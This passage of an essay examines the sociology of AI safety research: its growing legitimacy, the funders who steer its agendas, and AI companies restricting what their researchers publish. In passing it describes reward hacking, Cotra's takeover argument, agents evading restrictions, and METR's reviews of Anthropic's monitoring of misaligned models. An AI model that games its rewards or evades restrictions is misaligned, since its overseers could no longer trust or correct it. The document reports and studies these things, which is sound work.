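In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley found a way to raise the subject that their colleagues would accept. One of them, Dario Amodei, told Conn's programme that he had found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing thought-provoking but wanted problems he could test on the systems people were already building. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) therefore mentions superintelligence in its introduction mainly to set it aside. The researchers argue that a discussion of accidents doesn't need extreme scenarios, which can make it too speculative. They define an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour that results from a poorly designed machine learning system.

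"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by the stage of design at which something went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Two of its five problems begin with a mistake in the objective function, the formula that scores how well the system is doing. In the first, negative side effects, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. In the second, reward hacking, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision.

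The third problem, scalable oversight, arises when designers know what they want but find it impractical to check the robot's work often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but few people would buy one that asks about every object. The last two problems arise from learning. A robot that experiments with ways of mopping might put a wet mop into an electrical socket, so it needs a safe way to explore. Habits it learned in an office could also be dangerous on a factory floor, a problem called distributional shift.

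A student could write a paper on reward hacking without having an opinion about extinction, and reviewers could judge it as they would any other machine learning paper. The work was still connected to the older fear. Amodei told his interviewers that if a system far more powerful than people had these same problems, the result would be something like the scenarios Bostrom describes. A year later he told the blogger jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, that the most valuable safety research also helped to solve present problems.

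The paper was received more warmly than Amodei had expected. News stories praised Google for being practical, and Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, was quoted as saying that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought such critics had objected mainly because the subject was vague and they couldn't see how anyone would work on it. Krueger also credits the paper, together with the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference, with giving the field some legitimacy. This is again testimony from people who wanted the field to succeed, but Etzioni's praise is harder to discount because he was a critic.

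*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* won acceptance for work on five technical problems, but the prediction that had drawn the ridicule remained about as controversial as before. Etzioni could welcome the research and still think that an AI catastrophe was remote. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and economic effects, but their new framing treated these as separate from accidents. Under their definition, a company that knowingly sells a discriminatory system has not had an accident, because the system does what its designers expected. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original paper's categories with real cases and looked for aspects of each case that such frameworks handle badly.

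### *Nature*'s editorial and the low bar

By 2023 people who feared extinction had much more distinguished allies. Krueger had proposed the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety released in May, and more than 100 AI professors signed it, according to *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023). Dismissals also became more public. When Geoffrey Hinton began to warn about AI that spring, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, told readers to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems.

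In a June editorial, *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and questioned the motives of people who did. They compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues, a comparison quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024). They added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

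Price replies that in risk management, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The usual calculation multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people counts as an expected loss of 8,000 lives.

Price illustrates the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that the cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. He treats that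 rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could cause human extinction.

Price argues that the burden of proof is therefore unequal. People who want to investigate the danger need only show that it is a realistic possibility, but people who want to dismiss it must be almost certain that it isn't real. *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain, and Price considers their dismissal close to reckless. He says he isn't taking a side on how large the risk is, but he co-founded the Cambridge centre, so he is hardly neutral on whether people should study it.

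Taken too far, the rule would let anyone delay anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets money from someone by promising an enormous but very improbable reward. Price answers that decision-makers should consider the expertise of whoever gives the warning, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

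His reply is a good answer to the request for silence, since discussion takes few resources and is one of the ways to find out whether a danger is real. The editors' suspicion of technology firms doesn't change this, because a company can profit from talking about a danger that exists. The rule is less helpful for dividing a budget, since many imaginable catastrophes would meet a low threshold and it gives no way to decide how much money each should get. Price also treats a false alarm about cold fusion as wasting only some time and money, but *Nature*'s editors thought that talk of extinction also distracted people from present harms. Whether it does is a factual question that the rule can't settle. Price would have researchers study both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

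### What a sceptic may refuse

A field is entitled to reject weakly supported claims. Every grant committee does so, and a rejected applicant may simply have had a poor proposal. In 2016, a *New Scientist* editorial argued that private investors should bear the risk of cold fusion research until there was a compelling reason to think it would work. Price called the editorial an example of the trap, but a public funder with better-supported applications could reasonably agree with the editorial.

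A sceptical field differs from a trapped one in that its members would look at new evidence. In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers about cold fusion. Only about a third found the evidence for nuclear reactions even somewhat convincing, yet the reviewers agreed almost unanimously that funding agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals. Some cold fusion researchers complain that the funding never came, so a stated willingness to consider proposals may not be enough. Etzioni's response to "Concrete Problems" also looks like ordinary scepticism, since he praised the work once someone had made the questions precise.

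Dietterich is another sceptic who objects to the methods used. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group partly funded by supporters of effective altruism, invited about 20,000 AI researchers to answer a survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, 2,778 took part, about one in seven. Half of the respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 per cent or more.

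Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to answer the survey after reading its questions. He thought many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. He argued that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion, and he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. He still wanted funders to pay for research that assessed each risk and benefit properly, which is close to what Price wants.

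Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the organisers for not drawing on the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

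The survey shows that well over a thousand published AI researchers were willing to give a substantial probability to an outcome that the 2009 panel had wanted to reassure the public about. With so few replies, however, the 5 per cent figure is weak evidence of what the whole field believed, and even weaker evidence of how great the danger is. The survey also did not measure stigma, since a researcher can put a risk at 5 per cent on a form and never mention it to a hiring committee.

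### Standing since 2023

Demand from students is the strongest sign of change. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to view people who worried about existential risk with suspicion, as if they were "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with AI safety mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

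Career incentives in some areas have reversed. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students looking for supervisors and funders looking for people to give grants to were pushing some academics who study language processing towards mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network.

These figures and remarks concern safety research in general, much of which can be done without mentioning extinction, as "Concrete Problems" showed. The MATS application numbers indicate what young researchers want to do, but not whether a computer science department would hire someone whose main subject was human extinction. Some distrust remains. Krueger has warned that claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to conclude that people there are very confident and know very little.

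Senior scientists are still divided, though many are more courteous about it. Bengio, who once blamed science fiction, now campaigns for action against the risk. A week after the 2023 extinction statement, Ng wrote in his newsletter (*Existential Risk?*) that he didn't get it but really respected some of the scientists who had signed. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher made headlines around the world by leaving the industry over fears that its machines would become uncontrollable. Broad and Metz (2026) asked other researchers about such fears in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* Etzioni told them that "we are very far away" and that he would worry far more about an escaped virus. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, objected that the debate still uses a framing from before deep learning took off.

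Broad and Metz write that many of the world's top researchers find the fears wildly overblown, but they don't say how many. The AI Impacts survey can't supply the number either, because its respondents answered three years earlier, when AI systems were far less capable.

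## How funders and close networks favour existential risk

Most academics avoided existential risk, but a few wealthy donors paid people to study it. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

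### How much the donors spend

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that the funder had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups "navigating transformative AI". That total now appears well out of date. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that grants for technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, which makes $203 million before any grants for AI policy.

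The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a wider count. It puts public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds at about $400 million for 2025, out of more than $1 billion that the organisation directed to all its causes. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically that year. But by May a member of his staff, in the forum post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026.

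The five largest funders in the bulletin are:

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |

Many of these numbers are the compiler's best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives to another. With the smaller funders included, Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 money and a little over half of what the compiler expects for 2026.

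There seems to be no comparable count for present harms. One would be hard to make, since a study of biased hiring software might be funded by a civil rights grant or covered by a professor's salary. The nearest comparison is within Coefficient Giving itself. In June 2026 it invited proposals on AI and human wellbeing, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, and expected to spend $10–30 million, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Technion's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026) lists, as one example, a programme to help emerging economies cope with AI's disruption of their labour markets. The $10–30 million is 1 to 3 per cent of the AI grants that staff expected for the year. This isn't the ratio of funding between the two fields, because the call covers future harms as well as present ones and other donors pay for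 work on discrimination and surveillance.

### From a donor's priorities to a research agenda

In a collection of essays by staff at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, Ajeya Cotra argues that AI systems are more likely than not to take over if companies race to train the most powerful systems they can without specific countermeasures. People who believe this and consider the loss of humanity's future an enormous harm have an obvious reason to spend money on preventing a takeover.

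The same concern appears in grant criteria. In a call for work on AI governance that closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving asked for projects that would help humanity get through "extreme risks". The first risk it listed was permanent disempowerment or extinction by misaligned AI. The list was open-ended, so other dangers could qualify, but someone studying a present harm would probably have had to connect it to an extreme risk.

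Staff also influence projects after applications arrive. According to the May 2026 post, proposals often get "some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator". Increasingly, staff look for a gap in the field without waiting for a proposal, recruit someone to found an organisation that would fill it, and help that person get started. They closed one open call for proposals to make time for this. The post's examples of missing projects include a credible scorecard of AI companies and better ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million, so one employee's judgement can decide whether dozens of researchers have jobs. Berger wrote that he wanted to avoid the trap of fitting grantees into the funder's vision "almost like subcontractors".

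Some early grants appear to have depended on a researcher's outlook as well as on their ability and the project. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave two AI researchers scholarships totalling about $159,000, a small sum, as part of an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers" (*AI Scholarships*). "Value-aligned" could mean little more than caring about safety, or it could mean sharing the funder's philosophy.

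Funders can pass on their priorities by supporting training, which influences who is available to hire many years later, including at places they don't fund. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by students associated with a Stanford group on existential risk, who wanted a summer course for future safety researchers. The project became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 each and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger says they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

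Personal contact matters at each step. An organiser of online courses, discussing *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, noted that people often credited their entry into the field to direct encouragement from someone they had met at a workshop or other event. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. On the May 2026 post, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote that people straight out of university could do the job and named four colleagues as examples. Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

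The same people also move between funders, research groups and regulators. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and has hired people from Coefficient Giving and Longview. Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, later led safety work at the US government's centre for AI standards, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife had joined MATS. Transformer's sources said that people generally handle such ties in good faith. Even so, applicants without friends in the field start at a disadvantage, and critics may depend on the people they criticise for their next grant.

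People earn standing on the field's forums in a similar way. The Alignment Forum advises anyone who wants its members' trust to post a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. This is a reasonable test of skill, but the members judging the work already accept that alignment is an important problem, and someone who doubts that would still have to impress them.

Close networks can also narrow the range of research on catastrophic risk itself. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the rush into mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Hendrycks competes for the same money and attention, and Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, so such trends can reverse. But his complaint illustrates how a donor's preferences can put safety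 researchers at a disadvantage too.

### Ahmed and colleagues on the community's culture

The fullest study of how these practices fit together is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. They examined the forums, career advice, forecasts, papers and prizes that spread the AI safety community's ideas to learn how the community develops and maintains itself. They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. People drawn in by the community's moral ideas go on to do the research and forecasting that support those ideas, and the results attract more people.

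Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary computer science student in the United States who wants to understand the ethical consequences of AI. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the group's discussions persuade her to work on AI risk. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. Eventually she realises that the people who guided her decisions are also influencing companies, universities and governments. They also note the role of money. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund. The fund collapsed with his exchange that November, but the community continued.

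*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and uses it to warn about monoculture. When researchers rely heavily on trust and reputation, a mistaken idea can spread because respected people hold it. The paper proposes a code of conduct under which researchers share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims.

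Ahmed and colleagues show how someone could go from a reading group to a safety job without meeting a serious critic. Their method can't show how many people did so, or whether the community's beliefs are less accurate as a result. They also chose not to study the AI ethics community in depth, so their work gives no basis for saying that safety researchers are more insular. Ahmed is harsher in a later podcast episode, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, where she explains the field as a community sustained by a spiral of reproduced urgency. But urgency is poor evidence of this, since people would also feel it if the danger were real and close.

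Others think the charge of insularity is exaggerated. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points out that the community includes people from many countries and disciplines, some of whom would lose money if governments regulated AI strictly. But an international community can still depend on one foundation for funding. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports more disagreement among the 17 safety experts interviewed than outsiders might expect. However, one of the interview questions was which research would reduce existential risk the most, and people can disagree about that while agreeing on the field's purpose.

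### The reception of "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021 two researchers in the field published *Democratising Risk*, a long criticism of its methods. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre that Price, Rees and Tallinn had founded. They argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm (Cremer and Kemp, 2021).

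Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the most influential in the field. It defines existential risk by the loss of a vast amount of future value. In a later version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argued that this definition relies on utilitarian ethics, longtermism and transhumanism, the hope that technology will carry people beyond their present biological limits. Most people don't share these views, so Cremer and Kemp thought it undemocratic for a field that speaks for humanity to depend on them. They did not ask anyone to stop studying existential risk, and both described themselves as longtermists.

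In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer described how colleagues had reacted to drafts of the paper. It was in its 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because she and Kemp expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers argued fairly and improved the paper, but others accused the pair of bad intentions or a lack of rigour. Some tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. These people, often senior scholars, said in private that criticising effective altruism's central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." She said she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute.

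The funders' replies were friendly. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, wrote that the account pained him and offered to look for funding for other in-depth critiques. One grantmaker promised not to hold such criticism against the authors or their institutions in his decisions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, also wanted to pay for critiques of popular ideas in the movement.

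The paper itself drew more criticism. A commenter called Rubi thought it covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments, such as the case for speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones. Rubi argued that a field is right to stop funding people who consistently argue badly, but didn't think this paper came close to justifying that. Cremer replied that nobody expected the field's orthodox papers to answer every possible objection, but did not answer Rubi's question about whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". An anonymous commenter claimed that open disagreement would probably destroy their chances of a job or grant from effective altruist organisations.

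Émile Torres, a fierce critic of longtermism, later revealed that they had co-written an earlier version of the paper, which suggested another explanation for the hostility. Some readers thought the paper should have disclosed this and wondered whether it had influenced the reviewers. Cremer answered that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft, which she first saw in December 2020, and that the three had parted because she and Kemp wanted a different tone and content. She said the people who later discouraged publication had read a completely different paper and knew nothing about the early draft. She admitted that the likely reaction to Torres's name had been one reason for ending the collaboration, so by her account fear of the community's reaction influenced who wrote the paper as well as how they wrote it.

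Nobody suppressed the paper, which has been public since 2021 and which Cremer and Kemp republished as an anthology chapter in September 2024. Cremer doesn't report in her post that any funder withdrew money, and she later wrote that effective altruists had been kind to her since publication. Only she and Kemp have described the private warnings, and they named nobody. But they also said they didn't know whether the threat was real, which they would be unlikely to add if they had invented it. The episode is fairly good evidence that some senior researchers feared their funders, but weak evidence that the funders punish critics. The public promises are reassuring, but they came from a few individuals after the paper was out and attracting attention, so an unknown student with the same criticisms might have found them harder to rely on.

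Fear of losing work or funding can keep people from publishing criticism, even if the fear is mistaken. In January 2023 a group of effective altruists published *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, a long critique of the movement, and stayed anonymous because they thought open criticism would endanger their careers and future funding. The size of this effect is almost impossible to measure, because a shortage of published criticism could mean either that critics are afraid or that few people have serious criticisms.

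People who wanted to work on existential risk also quarrelled among themselves. In a 2023 article, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer complained that effective altruists funded, populated and drove the field. A researcher who studies discrimination in hiring has less to fear from them, because her money usually comes from elsewhere. She is more likely to notice that students who might have joined her are taking paid places in safety programmes.

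### Choosing causes and choosing conclusions

The simplest defence of the donors is that the money is theirs. Cremer had called for the movement to break up its big funding bodies and give ordinary members some control over grants. The podcast Critiques of EA (2023) links to one reply, titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money". A commenter on Cremer's post argued similarly that an animal rights foundation may surely prefer applicants who care about animals. Another commenter answered that a funder can choose the topic and still judge researchers by the quality of their work, whatever they conclude.

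That distinction is right in principle but hard to keep in practice. As a third commenter observed, a foundation might start by assuming only that animals deserve moral consideration. But as its staff repeatedly assess researchers, they may come to favour those who also share their views about what follows from that assumption. An AI safety funder could similarly move from caring about catastrophe to rewarding a particular theory of how it will happen. This could happen without bad faith, because reviewers tend to judge work as weaker when it contradicts their beliefs.

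The same discussion included an example from outside AI. Michael Plant, a philosopher, had spent years urging GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to Open Philanthropy, to take measures of happiness seriously. He came to suspect that its staff thought he was a crank. An Open Philanthropy employee then explained that he had looked into happiness research in 2015, found serious problems with the studies and moved on, but never published a full account. Plant had been unable to tell whether Open Philanthropy had ignored his case or rejected it. Other effective altruists kept asking him what GiveWell thought. When funders and donors defer to one another like this, a researcher who applies to several of them may in effect be judged on a single opinion.

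A better defence is that the donors paid for work nobody else would support. Berger writes that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about rapid AI progress when his organisation began, and US federal agencies still show little interest in alignment. The first MATS grant probably took nothing away from research on present harms, because nobody else was competing to fund a student side project. This argument justifies the early grants more easily than the current ones, because a funder spending about $1 billion a year can determine what much of the field works on as well as fill its gaps.

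The donors have also funded some of their critics. For example, Transformer's long article about the dangers of the community's insularity described Coefficient Giving's part in that insularity. This is evidence that the donors tolerate criticism, though tolerating a critical article is easier than supporting a rival research programme for years.

Most of what is known about these donors shows them funding the work they consider most important, which leaves researchers free to study something else with other money. Funders come closest to dictating research when their staff decide which organisation should exist and then recruit someone to run it, because that person joins an agenda that others have already set. Selective funding is also more restrictive for people like Cremer and Kemp, who study existential risk by unorthodox methods and have few other donors to ask.

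Open applications leave more room for ideas that the funder doesn't already have. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), EA Funds says it takes applications from anyone partly because they turn up "projects nobody thought to ask for". Coefficient Giving has instead put more effort into projects its staff design. New donors may help, but Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of them, so their choices may not be very independent. The OpenAI Foundation, which the bulletin expects to become one of the largest, has a different conflict of interest because it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

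## How AI companies control what their researchers study and publish

A company that employs AI researchers can refuse to pay for a study, as a donor can, but it can also stop them from publishing the finished paper. The largest AI companies hold the models, usage records and incident reports that outsiders would need to check the results or do the study themselves.

### From an idea to a published paper

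Review procedures differ between companies and keep changing, but employees of Google, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described similar stages. A researcher first chooses a project, sometimes only after asking people outside the research team. In 2020 Google asked its scientists to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain topics, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020).

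After doing the work, the researcher submits a draft for approval. Google's reviewers ordinarily checked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. The former OpenAI employee who described that company's review to Transformer said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was sound. After any revisions, the company allows publication, delays it or refuses it.

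A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Uneven standards can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose ten teams at a company study whether its products harm users, and five find harm while five don't. If reviewers approve all five papers that found no harm but only one that did, outsiders will see six papers, only one of which reports harm.

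Expecting a refusal also changes which projects people begin. A researcher might have to choose between spending six months measuring the jobs lost to her employer's product and spending them making the product run faster. She thinks the jobs study would be twice as valuable but has only a one in three chance of approval, while the engineering paper is almost certain to be approved. The expected value of the jobs study is then about two thirds that of the engineering paper, so she works on speed. The company has no refusal on record because she never proposed the jobs study. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a company is permissive, since its staff may have learned what not to submit. Vague rules probably make this worse, because a cautious researcher will avoid topics that the reviewers would have allowed.

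Companies were not always so strict. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from the commercial side and that people could pursue research without an obvious commercial use. He suspected that this would be harder now. According to Transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their control over research around 2022, when they began to sell products in earnest. The best-known dispute at Google's main research division came earlier, in 2020.

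### Google in 2020

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" examined the harms of building ever larger language models. Two of its four authors, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, worked at the University of Washington. The other two, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led the Ethical AI team at Google, which already used a large language model in its search engine. The four argued that training such models uses a lot of energy, and that the environmental damage falls mostly on the people least likely to benefit. Text collected from the internet overrepresents dominant views and contains abuse, and developers gather too much of it to document properly. The paper compared a model trained on this text to a parrot because it combines words according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Readers still assume that fluent text was written by someone who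 means it, so the models could spread prejudice and false information convincingly. The paper recommended weighing these harms before building a larger model and putting more effort into choosing and documenting data.

In November 2020, after the authors submitted the paper to the FAccT conference, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw it or take the names of Google employees off it. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. She wrote that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent an email to an internal group for women and their allies, criticising how the company treated staff from underrepresented groups. Within days, Google ended her employment with immediate effect.

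Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks for review. He also said they had ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias.

Although the two accounts differ on whether Gebru was fired or resigned, they agree that she set conditions for staying and that Google chose to end her job immediately when she had proposed negotiating a departure date. They also agree that Google objected to the paper appearing under its employees' names. Dean's complaint about missing research, if correct, was a good reason to ask for more references and a fuller discussion, but a much weaker reason to demand withdrawal. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper,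 which appeared in March 2021. Google could not have blocked its publication altogether, because Bender and McMillan-Major did not work there.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Gebru later founded DAIR, which published the reply to the 2023 pause letter.

The review of "sensitive topics" was separate and began before the dispute over the paper. Three employees told Dave and Dastin of Reuters that it started in June 2020. According to an internal page, seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". The topics included face analysis, the categorisation of people by race or gender, China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, location data, religion and self-driving vehicles. Reuters reported that they also included content recommendation systems and any study of bias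 in Google's services.

In at least three cases, managers asked researchers not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. One of the papers concerned recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses videos on YouTube. A draft seen by Reuters said that these systems could promote disinformation and discriminatory results, and lead to political polarisation. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. The wording changed before the paper came out. Google declined to comment on the Reuters story.

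Some of these controls are ordinary prudence. Research that uses location data can break privacy law, so a lawyer should see the plan before anyone collects the data. But asking researchers for a positive tone at the end of a project does not protect anyone's privacy. Google's staff also have far better evidence about bias in Google's services than anyone else, so the public loses more when they are discouraged from studying it than when they are discouraged from studying the oil industry.

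### Papers held back at DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com reported in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals.

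A company that finds a better way to build a model has an obvious reason to keep it from rivals for six months. Other scientists can't build on the method in the meantime, as the head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, complained. People who think AI is advancing too fast might see the delay as a benefit.

Some of the restrictions are harder to explain by competition. Researchers also said that the company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Publishing a comparison that Google loses may hurt sales, but it gives rivals little to copy, and a paper about a flaw in another company's product reveals none of Google's methods. There might be a security reason to delay such a paper, but only until the other company has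 fixed the flaw.

OpenAI was accused of having become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the company in September 2025, and at least one other member of the team had also left. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to WIRED's sources, cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Economic harms concern both sides of the wider dispute, since job losses are a present harm in some trades and *ARCHES* listed economic displacement as a possible route to extinction.

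Shortly after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. A company that releases a technology arguably should do more than describe its effects, but that doesn't justify withholding a sound finding. The studies that OpenAI supposedly blocked remain unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers were hiding bad news or rejecting weak papers. Cunningham now works at the non-profit METR, where OpenAI doesn't review his work, but he no longer has an employee's access to its data.

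### What outsiders need from the companies

Anyone can question a released chatbot and publish its answers. A university researcher could test whether it gives worse medical advice to people who write in a dialect, but she would need the company's conversation records to learn how often this happens to real patients. Researchers who study loss of control also need internal access to learn how often a company's AI agents have evaded a restriction, or how capable its unreleased models are. Even a job at the company may not help, since some employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

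Anthropic wrote an internal account of the dangers of its own models and published a redacted version, the *Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed parts of the account in 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

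Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report, and these led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could report that the omitted examples had changed their opinion, but readers couldn't examine those examples.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues said that its comments led only to minor changes in wording, clarifications and improvements in method, and didn't change their conclusions. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also let METR publish *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which concluded that the company's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. So dependence on a company doesn't always produce a flattering review. But an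 unused veto can make a reviewer more careful about what to write, for the same reason that an expected refusal affects an employee.

METR got much deeper access for its next study, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. They estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

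Because METR had deeper access, Anthropic had more to redact. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to METR, the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regretted that they also covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. Readers who doubt that progress will keep accelerating would want to see that analysis. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least knew where evidence was missing.

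### Bargaining over the right to publish

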